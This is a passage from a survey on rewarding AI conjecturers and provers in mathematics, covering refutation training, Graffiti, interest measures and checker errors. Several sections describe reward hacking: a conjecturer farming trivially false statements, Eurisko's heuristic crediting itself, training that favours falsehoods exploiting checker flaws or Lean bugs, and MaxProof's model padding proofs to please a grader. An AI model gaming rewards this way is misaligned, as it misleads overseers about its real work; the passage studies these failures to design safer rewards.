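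Refutation was also useful to AlphaProof in its own right at the 2024 Olympiad, where several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Another model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones, which left the correct answers for full proof attempts.

### Training models to find counterexamples

In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models specifically to refute statements. They made candidates for refutation by deleting a hypothesis from a proved theorem. For example, for every integer n, if n > 0 and n² = 9, then n = 3. Without the hypothesis n > 0, the statement is false, because n = −3 also satisfies n² = 9.

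This procedure, which they call mutation, produced 575,039 candidates from 321,929 theorems, taking less than a second per theorem. The candidates aren't guaranteed to be false. Lean first removes any hypothesis that the known proof doesn't use, but a proof can use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. For example, someone might prove that x² ≥ 0 for x > 0 by multiplying two positive numbers, but the statement is still true if x > 0 is deleted.

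One model suggests a counterexample and another writes the Lean proofs. Any genuine counterexample must violate the deleted hypothesis, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. Li and colleagues therefore divide the reward into 0.8 for proving that a counterexample exists and 0.2 for proving that something violates the deleted hypothesis. In the example, if the proofs use the suggested number, −3 earns the full reward of 1. The number 3 earns nothing, and −5 earns 0.2 because it is not positive but its square is 25.

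The smaller, intermediate reward seems to have helped. On the first attempt, the models found verified refutations for 49% of 3,000 candidates held back for testing, compared with 43% when training rewarded only complete refutations. With nine attempts, the figures were 54% and 47%. The unrefuted candidates include an unknown number of true statements.

The trained models also outperformed the best existing prover on 1,058 problems from textbooks of counterexamples, solving 222 on the first attempt compared with 127. One model suggests counterexamples and the other writes proofs, and most of the improvement came from training the proof writer. Before training, the two models solved 14.1% of the problems. This rose to 15.2% when only the model that suggests counterexamples was trained, 19.1% when only the proof writer was trained, and 20.9% when both were.

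Two problems make these results less certain. Lean accepts any valid proof that a counterexample exists, even if the proof writer ignored the suggested one, so a bad suggestion can receive credit for a good proof. An earlier draft of the paper also stated the target wrongly, keeping the theorem's conclusion instead of negating it. In the example above, the target would be a number with n² = 9 and n = 3, which 3 satisfies without refuting anything. Li and colleagues corrected the target but do not report whether they reran the experiments.

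The models in this system are rewarded for refuting statements that a fixed rule supplies. They cannot raise their reward by choosing falsehoods that are easier to refute, so rewarding them is much safer than rewarding a conjecturer.

### Measuring how close a graph comes to a counterexample

A reward can also measure how nearly an object refutes a conjecture. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, applied this idea to a conjecture that an earlier program, AutoGraphiX, had generated. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of a graph's adjacency matrix, which records the pairs of vertices that an edge joins. Let μ be the largest number of edges of which no two share a vertex. The conjecture was that every connected graph with n ≥ 3 vertices satisfies

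λ + μ ≥ √(n − 1) + 1.

A mathematician had already refuted it with a graph of about 600 vertices. Wagner looked for a smaller counterexample with n = 19, for which the right-hand side is about 5.243. A neural network decided whether to include each of the 171 possible edges, and its reward was higher when λ + μ was lower. After each batch, it trained on the best graphs. Four graphs with 19 vertices show how the reward guides the search:

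| Graph | λ + μ |
|---|---|
| Every vertex joined to every other | 18 + 9 = 27 |
| A single path | 1.975 + 9 = 10.975 |
| One hub joined to the other 18 vertices | 4.243 + 1 = 5.243, equal to the bound |
| Two hubs with eight leaves each, both joined to one more vertex | 3.162 + 2 = 5.162, a counterexample |

A reward of 1 for a refutation and 0 otherwise would not distinguish the first three graphs. Wagner's reward is higher for the path than for the complete graph, and higher still for the single hub. The network typically found the counterexample within a few hours on an ordinary computer.

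Wagner found no counterexample with fewer vertices and wrote that the conjecture appeared to be true up to 18. But *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* (2024) reports one with 18. Removing one leaf from the two-hub graph is enough to produce a counterexample, since λ + μ is then about 5.101, below the new bound of 5.123. A failed search for a counterexample is thus weak evidence that a conjecture is true, even when the reward suits the problem well.

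Failed searches can still be informative. Another conjecture claimed that a certain quantity is always positive. Wagner's best graph with 30 vertices had a value of about 0.4, so it was not a counterexample. But all the leading graphs had a long path with a star near its middle, and Wagner enlarged this pattern by hand to find a counterexample with 203 vertices.

The measure of closeness, like any intermediate reward, needs care. In the lecture slides *Finding counterexamples via reinforcement learning*, Wagner (2023) discusses a conjecture about trees and calls it a bad idea to reward outputs for resembling a tree. Wagner instead used an encoding in which every output is a tree, so the reward only had to measure how badly the tree violated the conjecture.

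### Whether the conjecturer should share the reward

These systems give good reasons to train on refutations and to reward a program for finding them. The argument for also rewarding whoever proposed the false statement goes back to the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), a teacher and students discuss Euler's conjecture that a polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube satisfies the equation, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside is a counterexample, since 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

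One response, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to deny that the hollow cube is a real polyhedron. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) agrees with Lakatos that this is a poor way to choose a definition. Monster-barring ignores the proof, so it is unclear whether the conjecture is true even under the new definition.

Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that fails for the counterexample. The proof of Euler's conjecture removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube. A better version of the conjecture therefore covers only polyhedra that can be flattened in this way. On this view, the false conjecture prompted the refutation that produced this new concept, so the conjecturer deserves some of the credit.

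One objection to rewarding false statements is that they are easy to generate. Most of the implications in the Equational Theories Project are false, and Li and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of statements that were probably false by deleting hypotheses. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), an account of AI agents working on ten research problems, draws the lesson from Lakatos that the hard part is understanding why a conjecture fails or holds. Euler's conjecture was valuable because, unlike most false statements, it was plausible and had an instructive proof.

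None of the systems in this section rewards a conjecturer for refuted statements. Minimo trains its conjecturer on theorems, and SOAR rewards its teacher for the student's progress. The others get their statements from people, translation models or fixed procedures, none of which are rewarded when a statement turns out to be false.

### How a conjecturer could farm refutations

The statements "n + k = n for every whole number n", with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are all different and all false, and a prover can refute each one by trying n = 0. A conjecturer rewarded for each refutation could produce them without end, and a rule against repeated statements would not stop it.

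Suppose a refutation pays b, a proof of a non-trivial theorem pays 1, and trivial theorems pay nothing. If the prover proves a share p of the conjecturer's serious statements and refutes a share q, a serious statement earns p + qb on average. A farmed falsehood earns b every time, so farming pays better when

b > p/(1 − q).

If the prover proves 20% of the serious statements and refutes another 20%, the threshold for b is 0.25. For a weaker conjecturer, with 5% proved and 45% refuted, it is about 0.09. With b = 0.5 and the stronger conjecturer, a serious statement earns 0.3 on average and a farmed falsehood earns 0.5. If the conjecturer starts with equal weights for the two kinds and multiplies each weight by 1 plus its average reward every round, farmed falsehoods make up about 95% of the output after 20 rounds. They also take almost no time to refute, so the imbalance in reward per hour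 of computing is even larger.

One possible safeguard is to reward refutations in proportion to how surprising they are. Before the prover starts, a forecaster estimates the probability t that the statement is true, and the reward for a refutation is bt. If b = 0.5 and the forecaster gives "n + 5 = n" a 1% chance of being true, the reward for refuting it is 0.005. The claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime holds for many small values of n, so a forecaster might give it an 80% chance, and the reward for refuting it would be 0.4.

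If the forecaster is well calibrated on every kind of statement, a share 1 − t of the statements it rates at t are false. Their average payment is then at most

bt(1 − t),

which never exceeds b/4 and is close to 0 for obvious falsehoods. Real forecasters have blind spots, though, and a conjecturer would learn to exploit them. For example, "no positive whole number is divisible by k" passes every test of small cases when k is large. The forecaster would have to keep training on such refutations until it stopped expecting the statements to be true.

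The prover could act as the forecaster, so that the conjecturer would be rewarded for a refuted statement only if the prover had predicted a proof. This avoids training another model, but it is easy to find false statements for which a weak prover predicts a proof. When one model both proposes and proves statements, as in Minimo, training the conjecturer also changes the forecasts that determine its reward.

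A rule closer to Lakatos's argument would reward the conjecturer for a refuted statement only if it then repairs the statement and the prover proves the repaired version. This excludes "n + 5 = n", because any added hypothesis about n that made the statement true would make it vacuous. But a conjecturer could take a known theorem, delete a hypothesis, get the resulting statement refuted, and put the hypothesis back. Requiring the repaired theorem to be new and moderately hard would prevent this.

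Even then, a conjecturer with a new theorem ready could earn an extra b by first stating it without one of its hypotheses. To remove that incentive, the rule must give the false statement and its repair together no more reward than the repaired theorem would have earned alone. The rule then rewards only the proof and adds nothing for the refutation.

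## Paying for statements that fit the examples or satisfy a judge

Some programs keep a statement without trying to prove it. Older ones keep it if it holds for every example they have stored. Newer ones keep it if it scores well on a measure of how interesting it is, or if a language model rates it highly. Most of these programs do not train on the statements they select. However, designers could use any of these selection rules as a reward, and a false statement can satisfy each of them.

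### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti in the mid-1980s. It stored a table of graphs and their invariants, numbers such as the count of edges. DeLaViña explains in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti* that the program generated inequalities between invariants and treated one as a conjecture if no stored graph violated it. Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs in a session. When someone found a counterexample, Fajtlowicz added it to the table and ran the program again.

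This test alone lets too much through. In the early 1990s Fajtlowicz therefore added the Dalmatian rule, which Larson and Van Cleemput (2015), in *Automated Conjecturing I*, state as two tests for a new bound on a chosen invariant:

- Truth: the bound holds for every stored object.
- Significance: for at least one stored object, it is strictly better than every bound the program has kept so far.

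The program then drops any older bound that is no longer the best for some object.

The independence number α of a graph is the size of the largest set of vertices in which no two share an edge. Suppose the program searches for lower bounds on α and stores three graphs: a star with three leaves (α = 3), a path of four vertices (α = 2) and a cycle of six vertices (α = 3). The diameter is the greatest distance between two vertices, the radius is the greatest distance from the most central vertex, and the maximum degree is the largest number of edges at one vertex. The table gives the value of each proposed bound.

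| Proposed bound | Star | Path | Cycle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Kept, as the first bound |
| α ≥ radius | 1 | 2 | 3 | Kept, and replaces α ≥ 1 |
| α ≥ diameter | 2 | 3 | 3 | Rejected, because the path has α = 2 |
| α ≥ maximum degree | 3 | 2 | 2 | Kept, as the best bound for the star |

The two remaining bounds together give the exact value of α for all three graphs, so no further bound can be significant and the search stops. Erdős, Saks and Sós proved the radius bound, one of Graffiti's early conjectures, for every connected graph. The degree bound is false, since every vertex of a triangle has degree 2 but α is 1. Once someone adds the triangle to the table, the program drops the degree bound and resumes its search.

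Each kept bound must be the best for some object, so the program never keeps more bounds than it has objects, but a kept bound can still be false. *The Optimist* (2024) describes a later program, TxGraffiti, that fits linear bounds to a table of invariants and ranks them by touch number, the number of objects for which the two sides of the inequality are equal. In the example, the true radius bound and the false degree bound both have a touch number of 2.

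### How many of Graffiti's conjectures were true

Published counts of false conjectures cover only parts of the output. Brewster, Dinneen and Faber (1995), in *A computational attack on the conjectures of Graffiti*, tested about 200 of the conjectures on every graph with ten or fewer vertices, more than 12 million graphs. They refuted over 40, so at least a fifth were false. The true share could be much higher, because a counterexample may need more than ten vertices. The counterexample that Wagner's network found to the AutoGraphiX conjecture has 19.

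Eleven of the refuted conjectures each failed for a single graph. For six of them, it was the graph with two vertices and one edge, which was missing from Graffiti's table. Requiring at least three vertices would probably repair these six. Four other conjectures had only three to eight small counterexamples, but Brewster and colleagues extended each set to an infinite family.

DeLaViña later wrote a successor, Graffiti.pc, and ran it for about 70 hours on a single invariant. The run used about 200 graphs for the significance test and about 40,000 more for the truth test. DeLaViña sent 18 conjectures from the run to a mailing list. By the time the account was published, mathematicians had proved four and refuted one. The refuted conjecture was a by-product that the Dalmatian rule had not selected.

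Mathematicians are still settling the rest. Ferudun (2026), in *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees*, proved three conjectures from the program's list, and *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194* (2026) refutes another. These counts overstate the quality of the raw output, since Fajtlowicz announced only a selection and mathematicians choose which conjectures to work on. False conjectures also take up mathematicians' time. *Refutation of Spectral Graph Theory Conjectures with Search Algorithms* (2024) notes that graph theorists have spent weeks or months on Graffiti's conjectures, and tests algorithms that search for counterexamples.

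### How many false statements survive testing

Suppose a false statement fails for a share q of all objects. The chance that it passes n independent random tests is

(1 − q)^n.

For q = 1% and n = 200, this is about 13%. A program that tests a million such statements therefore keeps about 134,000 of them. If it also tests 10,000 true statements, about 7% of the statements it keeps are true. The table shows how many of a million false statements pass for other values of q and n.

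| Share of objects that refute the statement | 200 tests | 40,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 134,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 819,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 980,000 | 18,000 | 0 |
| One in a million | 999,800 | 961,000 | 368,000 |

More tests remove the false conjectures that are easy to refute, as many candidates are, but leave those with rare counterexamples. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) describes a project in which language models wrote 792 conjectures about soluble groups, a class of algebraic structures. About 420 were distinct, and computer tests found no counterexample to 40 of those.

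The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample, but stored examples seldom are. One of the conjectures that Brewster and colleagues refuted fails for about 1.7 million of the 12 million small graphs, or 14%. It would pass 80 random tests about six times in a million. It more likely reached Graffiti's list because the stored graphs differed from typical small graphs.

Tests on whole numbers have a similar weakness, since they usually start with the smallest numbers. Larson and Van Cleemput generated bounds on π(x), the number of primes up to x, from 49 numbers below 440. They checked three of the more promising bounds up to 1,000,000. Two held throughout, and the third failed at 467.

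### Why selecting for strength favours near misses

The Dalmatian rule favours the strongest bound that the examples allow, which makes false conjectures more likely. Suppose f and g are two invariants, and the program looks for the largest constant c such that f ≥ c·g for every stored object. That constant is the smallest value of f/g among the stored objects. The correct constant is the smallest value of f/g over all objects, which cannot be larger. The program's constant is therefore either correct or too large, and if it is too large, the conjecture is false.

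For example, let f/g be spread evenly between 1 and 2. In a random sample of 200 objects, the smallest ratio is about 1.005 on average. The conjecture f ≥ 1.005g then fails for about 0.5% of objects. A larger sample brings the constant closer to 1, but the constant stays above 1, so the conjecture is still false. The conjecture f ≥ 0.9g is true, but the program rejects it because it is weaker than the false one.

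Two things partly protect Graffiti. The objects with the smallest ratio are often simple graphs, such as stars and cycles, which people tend to include in the table. The program also builds its formulas from simple constants. If c must be a multiple of 1/2, the stored objects rule out 1.5, so the strongest remaining choice is 1, which is correct.

Simple formulas can still fit by coincidence. One of Larson and Van Cleemput's generated bounds is

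π(x) ≤ (d² + 1)²,

where d is the number of decimal digits of x. For one-digit numbers the right side is 4, and there are exactly 4 primes below 10. For two-digit numbers it is 25, and there are exactly 25 primes below 100. The bound therefore looks perfectly sharp. For three-digit numbers it is 100, which is safe below 440, but 547 is the 101st prime. A mathematician would reject the bound at sight, because the number of primes grows far faster than any power of the number of digits. The truth and significance tests have no access to that argument.

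The preference for strength can also produce statements that would matter if they were true. Another run conjectured that every even number x above 2 is a sum of two primes in at least d − 1 ways, where d is again the number of digits in x. This implies Goldbach's conjecture for every even number from 10 upwards. Larson and Van Cleemput found no exception up to 1,000,000, but a system that rewards only proofs would give the conjecture no reward because it is unproven.

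### Matching the digits of a constant

Numerical agreement is much stronger evidence when a conjecture concerns a single number. *The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) describes a program that proposes formulas for constants such as e and π by matching their digits. One of its formulas is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − 4/(7 − …)))).

Stopping the fraction one level later each time gives 3, 2.75, 2.7222, 2.71875 and 2.71833, which approach e = 2.71828….

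If a search compares 10^15 pairs of a formula and a target, and the values behave like random numbers between 0 and 1, about 10^15 × 10^(−d) pairs will agree to d digits by chance. The expected number of coincidences is 100,000 at 10 digits and 10^(−35) at 50 digits. Checking one more digit cuts this number tenfold and usually takes little extra computation, whereas testing a claim about all graphs may require a kind of graph that nobody has thought of.

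Real constants don't always behave like random numbers. For example, e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from one by less than 10^(−12), for reasons that number theory explains. A formula that matches a constant to many digits is therefore very likely to be true, but the match does not prove it. Some of the Ramanujan Machine's formulas were easy to prove in hindsight, while others stayed open.

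### From fit to interest

A statement can fit every example and be true without being worth having. One of Graffiti's geometry conjectures is that, of two lines from a corner of a triangle to the opposite side, the one that bisects the angle is never longer than the one that meets the middle of the side. This is correct, but Larson and Van Cleemput report that the geometry conjectures started no research because nobody had been looking for such bounds.

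Douglas Lenat's 1970s program AM used 243 hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb, to try to judge interest directly. According to TxGraffiti's documentation, AM rediscovered prime numbers and divisibility and proposed versions of famous conjectures. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also write new heuristics. Eurisko gave each heuristic a worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery.

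Lenat reported in the 1980s that one new heuristic in his program soon reached almost the highest possible worth without doing any useful work. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. It did not change the conjectures, so checking whether they were true would not have exposed the fault.

### Learning a measure of interest

In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a program learn the measure instead. Their environment, FERMAT, begins with a few definitions. At each step, a program can build a new definition, state a conjecture, or ask an automatic prover to settle one. It receives a reward of 1 when it produces an item on a fixed list and 0 otherwise. For number theory, the list holds 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook. It includes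 Goldbach's conjecture, so stating that conjecture earns the same reward as stating a listed theorem.

These rewards are rare, so the program needs a guide to which items are worth developing. EvoAbstract searches for such a guide, a short Python program that scores every new item. A language model repeatedly rewrites the best scoring programs, and every eight rounds a second step extracts useful pieces for reuse. EvoAbstract rates each scoring program by how many listed items a search using it finds in 60 seconds. The table gives averages from three starting points. The third is a finite field (a number system with 27 elements), which has its own list of 67 items.

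| Measure of interest | Zero, successor and equality | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Fewest construction steps, the best hand-written measure | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Written by GPT-4o in one attempt | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Evolved without reusable pieces | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolving the measure clearly helped, especially when it started from basic arithmetic. It is unclear whether the reusable pieces helped, because EvoAbstract led from one starting point and trailed from two, and its lead of 1.6 items is small compared with a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs.

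Even the best average covers only about 13% of the 180 items, and few of the listed conjectures were among those found. The learned measures also overrated the concept of equality, which is useful at the start, and the search then filled up with redundant or vacuous statements. A fixed list gives no reward for discoveries outside it, so it can only train a measure to recognise mathematics that people already value.

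### Testing measures against mathematicians' choices

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, compared several measures with mathematicians' choices. The main data come from Mathlib, the largest Lean library, whose contributors list the main results of each file. These lists give 3,205 theorems, which a good measure should rank above other theorems in the same area.

The score is the share of pairs in which the main result ranks higher, where each pair has one main result and one other theorem. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two main results have ratings of 5 and 2, and three other theorems have ratings of 4, 1 and 1. The main result ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the score is about 0.83.

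The ratio of proof length to statement length, which the Self-play Theorem Prover uses as a filter, scored 0.685, so it ranks the wrong theorem higher in almost a third of pairs. Gangloff points out that a dull calculation may be short to state but long to prove, whereas Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. A weighted combination of features of the statement, its proof and the results it builds on scored 0.783. A language-model judge given only the statement scored 0.759, and adding its rating to the features raised their score to 0.813.

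The features had an advantage because they included the proof. When Gangloff showed the judge the proof too, it matched the features on main results. The judge was also a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

Every statement in this test is a proved theorem, so the scores cannot show whether a measure would also rate attractive false statements highly. The best features also cannot be computed for a conjecture without a proof. A second test, on results from 20,144 research papers, comes closer to a conjecturer's situation. At picking out the results that authors stated in their introductions, features of the statement alone scored 0.529, barely better than chance, while the judge scored 0.669.

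Training would also push a conjecturer towards small changes that raise its reward, and the measures are poor at comparing close variants. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions and generalisations of 1,467 chosen results. After Gangloff excluded clues from the surrounding text, the features identified the original in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance. This small gain almost disappeared for kinds of variant absent from the training data.

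### Agents that select by criticism

Several recent systems ask language models to choose the conjectures. Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, score each candidate for how fundamental, new and significant it is, and then translate it into Lean. They then try to prove it with two automatic tools, a search for a library theorem that settles it at once and a general-purpose tactic. They count failure as a good sign, because it suggests that the statement is neither known nor trivial. All 20 of their candidates passed this test, but any false statement, such as 2 + 2 = 5, would pass too. The unrepaired difficulty reward has the same flaw, and here only the earlier scoring can keep false statements out.

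*Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a system of the same name that aims for conjectures that are valuable in their own right and then tries to prove or refute them. Its main example concerns neural networks with one hidden layer that turn n numbers into n numbers. If the Jacobian determinant of such a network is positive at a point, then close to that point the network neither merges different inputs nor reverses orientation. Moonshine conjectured that if the determinant is positive everywhere, no two different inputs give the same output.

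Moonshine's agents, using two different language models, found separate proofs of this for networks with n + 1 hidden units. The case of n units is easy, and the case of n + 2 or more is open. Chen and Jiang regard the proofs as preliminary evidence for the general conjecture. The evidence is limited, because with n + 1 units, changes in only one direction leave the last layer's output the same. This lets the proofs reduce the problem to a function of one variable that always rises or always falls. With more units there are at least two such directions, and the argument no longer applies.

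*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts more effort into criticism. Explorer agents develop a conjecture together with partial arguments for or against it, and critic agents check the arguments and judge the conjecture's value. Another agent then looks for a direct proof or a counterexample without seeing the arguments. The system sets aside any conjecture that these steps seem to settle, so it selects for statements that have some support but remain unsettled. Long and colleagues state that passing the checks does not certify truth.

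Long and colleagues gave 100 of the resulting conjectures to a separate proving system for five hours each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 undecided. About a quarter of the settled conjectures were false despite the criticism, and the false share of all 100 could be from 11% to 65%. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of the undecided cases to the difficulty of the proof and six to a missing assumption, which suggests that those six are false as written. They count a refutation as a success because it shows that the statement was precise enough to settle. That is reasonable for a source of research problems, but a reward based on the critics' approval would have rewarded all 11 false conjectures.

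None of these systems trains its conjecturer on the judge's verdicts, whereas Self-Guided Self-Play trains its conjecturer on those of its Guide. The conjecturer therefore cannot learn which statements the judge overrates, although selecting the best-rated candidates from a large pool would still favour such statements.

### A conjecture that passed every check

HypothesiX combines GPT-5 with an additional reasoning layer. Das used it to generate 78 conjectures about prime numbers, asking in one prompt for something simple but non-trivial. Das proved some of the results by hand and tested others numerically. To measure non-triviality, Das converted the text of each conjecture into a list of numbers and calculated its distance from a group of known conjectures. A false statement can lie at any distance, so this measure doesn't test whether a conjecture is true.

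One of the conjectures concerns twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Let Q be a product of different primes that include 2 and 3, and sort the primes up to x by their remainder when divided by Q. Consider each remainder r for which neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q. Take the number of primes with remainder r or the number with remainder r + 2, whichever is smaller, and add up these values to get B_Q(x). HypothesiX conjectured that for every x ≥ 7 and every such Q, the number of twin-prime pairs up to x is at most

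B_Q(x) + 2.

The inequality is false, although Das found no exception when testing Q = 30 and Q = 210 for x up to 1,000,000, and wrote that current methods cannot prove it. It fails for Q = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 and x = 13. The only prime up to 13 that does not divide Q is 13, so no remainder r has a prime at both r and r + 2, and B_Q(13) is 0. The conjecture therefore allows at most two twin-prime pairs up to 13, but there are three: (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13).

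The tests missed this because they used Q = 30 and Q = 210. If neither prime in a pair divides Q, the pair contributes one prime to some remainder r and another to r + 2, so B_Q(x) is at least the number of such pairs. For both values of Q, the only pairs this leaves out are (3, 5) and (5, 7), and the extra 2 in the conjecture covers them. The inequality is therefore easy to prove for these values, and further tests on them could not have found a counterexample.

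## False statements that are accepted as proved

A rule that pays only for proofs would have paid nothing for HypothesiX's inequality about twin primes, unless the checker or judge made a mistake. A false acceptance occurs when a checker or judge passes a statement that is false or does not say what its author meant. It can happen in four ways:

- The proof checker has a bug. Lean has accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, because it mishandled one complicated kind of definition.
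- The formal statement does not say what its author meant. The claim that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is less than 1 for every n ≥ 2 is false, since the sum is 13/12 at n = 4. If a translator writes the fractions with Lean's whole-number division, which rounds down, every term becomes 0 and the claim is easy to prove.
- A language model grades a proof and misses an error, for instance where the proof says "it can be shown" in place of its hardest step.
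- A majority vote serves as the answer key. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving 12 five times and 10 three times. The vote rewards 12 even if the correct answer is 10.

### How a 2% error rate can spoil half the rewards

Suppose a conjecturer proposes 1,000 statements, of which 50 are true, and the prover proves 20 of the true ones. If the checker also wrongly accepts 2% of the 950 false statements as proved, 19 of the 39 rewarded statements (49%) are false.

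Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 statements are true and the rates stay the same. The prover proves 200 and the checker wrongly accepts 10, so only 4.8% of the rewarded statements are false.

In both cases a true statement is 20 times as likely to pass as a false one (40% against 2%), but when there are 19 false statements for every true one, almost as many false statements pass as true ones. To keep the false share of rewards at 5% in the first case, the checker's error rate would have to be about 0.1%. About 7.7% of the magma implications that don't start from a collapsing law are true, and a 2% error rate would make about 37% of the rewarded ones false.

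Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a checker wrongly passes one attempt in 1,000 and its errors are independent, a false statement has about a 3% chance of being accepted at least once in 32 attempts. If that happens, a difficulty reward scores the statement as a very hard theorem. With one false acceptance in 16 attempts, the repaired rule gives a reward of 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, because its zero reward applies only at a solve rate of 0.

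### Whether training raises the false share

Training on the rewarded statements can raise or lower the share of false statements, depending on whether the conjecturer can learn what causes the checker's errors. Suppose again that each round multiplies the weight of each kind of statement by 1 plus its average reward. If the checker errs at random, the weight of the true statements grows by 40% per round and that of the false ones by 2%, so the share of false statements falls.

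Now suppose that the 19 accepted falsehoods share a flaw that the checker always misses, and that the checker catches every other falsehood. The first batch still has 19 false statements among 39 rewarded ones. But the weight of the flawed statements doubles every round, so it soon exceeds the weight of the theorems.

| Training rounds | False share of rewards, random errors | False share of rewards, one flaw always missed |
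|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% |
| 5 | 16% | 85% |
| 10 | 4% | 97% |

A test of the checker before training would find a 2% error rate in both cases. Training favors false statements that exploit the flaw here because they are accepted every time, whereas the prover proves a true statement only 40% of the time. Theorems that the prover always proved would be rewarded just as often, so the danger is greatest when the worthwhile statements are hard to prove.

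Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar condition for a model that learns to answer a question from unreliable rewards. Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. Let J be the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In their model, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is positive, p falls towards 0, and random errors only slow it down. If J is negative, p rises towards 1. Training runs on Python problems, with errors added to the rewards on purpose, changed direction at J = 0 as the theory predicts.

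In the example with random errors, J is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, so training helps. But for a conjecturer, the first term is the prover's solve rate, which can be tiny. If the prover proves 1% of very hard theorems and the checker wrongly accepts 2% of falsehoods, J is −0.01, so even random errors favour the falsehoods over those theorems.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found the same division. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Egashira and colleagues instead rigged a checker for arithmetic problems to accept any answer containing a certain word. The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

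However, models vary in how well they tolerate random errors. A different model in Lv and colleagues' experiments collapsed when they reversed 30% of the rewards. In the Python experiments, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same J. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematics problems rather than the invention of new statements.

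### Bugs in Lean

Lean's kernel, the program that makes the final check on every proof, is much harder to fool than a language model, but the false Collatz disproof shows that it can accept a false statement. OpenAI has also told Lean's developers about soundness bugs, which let Lean accept proofs of false statements. It is unclear whether people searched for all of these bugs or a model found some while trying to earn reward.

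In 2026 two formal-methods specialists made a public bet of $256 on whether someone would, within a year, post an AI-generated Lean proof with a flaw that takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to find. The proof must pass Comparator, a tool that checks an untrusted proof against a trusted copy of the statement. Either a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean would count as a flaw.

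Both expect more soundness bugs and expect models to exploit them, but they disagree about whether a proof that exploits one would fool people for long. The one who bets that it wouldn't points out that Lean users can inspect a proof in many ways, and that an exploit that survives one inspection tends to fail another. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel.

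In the bet, reviewers quickly saw that the Collatz disproof was a cheat. A false proof is more likely to go unnoticed in a training loop, because nobody reads the millions of proofs the loop produces. If the loop relies on the kernel alone, an exploit that an expert would spot in minutes could earn reward for a whole run. We know from the known bugs that this is possible, but not how often it happens.

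### Statements that lost their meaning

A bug-free kernel would still accept the faulty version of the claim about fractions, because that version is true. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman reported 4,833 findings across five Lean benchmarks and confirmed 398 of them by mechanical proof. The findings ranged from vacuous statements, which make a prover's score too high, to unprovable ones, which make it too low. The total covers both kinds of error, so it is not a count of false acceptances.

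The risk is greatest when the conjecturer writes in ordinary language and another model translates its statements, as in GAR. The conjecturer could then earn reward for a false claim that the translator regularly turns into a true statement that is easy to prove. The Self-play Theorem Prover writes its statements directly in Lean, so any statement whose proof the kernel correctly accepts is true as written, though it may not mean what a reader would expect.

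### How a model learned to please a proof grader

Proofs in ordinary language have no kernel to check them. In *MaxProof*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how the AI company MiniMax trained a model to write such proofs for competition problems. A language model graded each proof against a marking scheme based on a known solution, and the grade was the reward. The training metrics looked healthy for several hundred iterations.

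The proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000. More than 80% came to follow one template, with numbered steps and a section headed "Verification", even where it made no mathematical sense. At the hardest points, the model wrote phrases such as "after simplification" instead of an argument.

MiniMax's *MaxProof*, a web article about the same work, compares the training grades with an independent scorer's grades. The share of proofs with a high training grade (at least 0.7) but a low independent grade (at most 0.3) rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% during the run. These are percentages of all sampled proofs, so the share of false proofs among the highly graded ones must have been larger.

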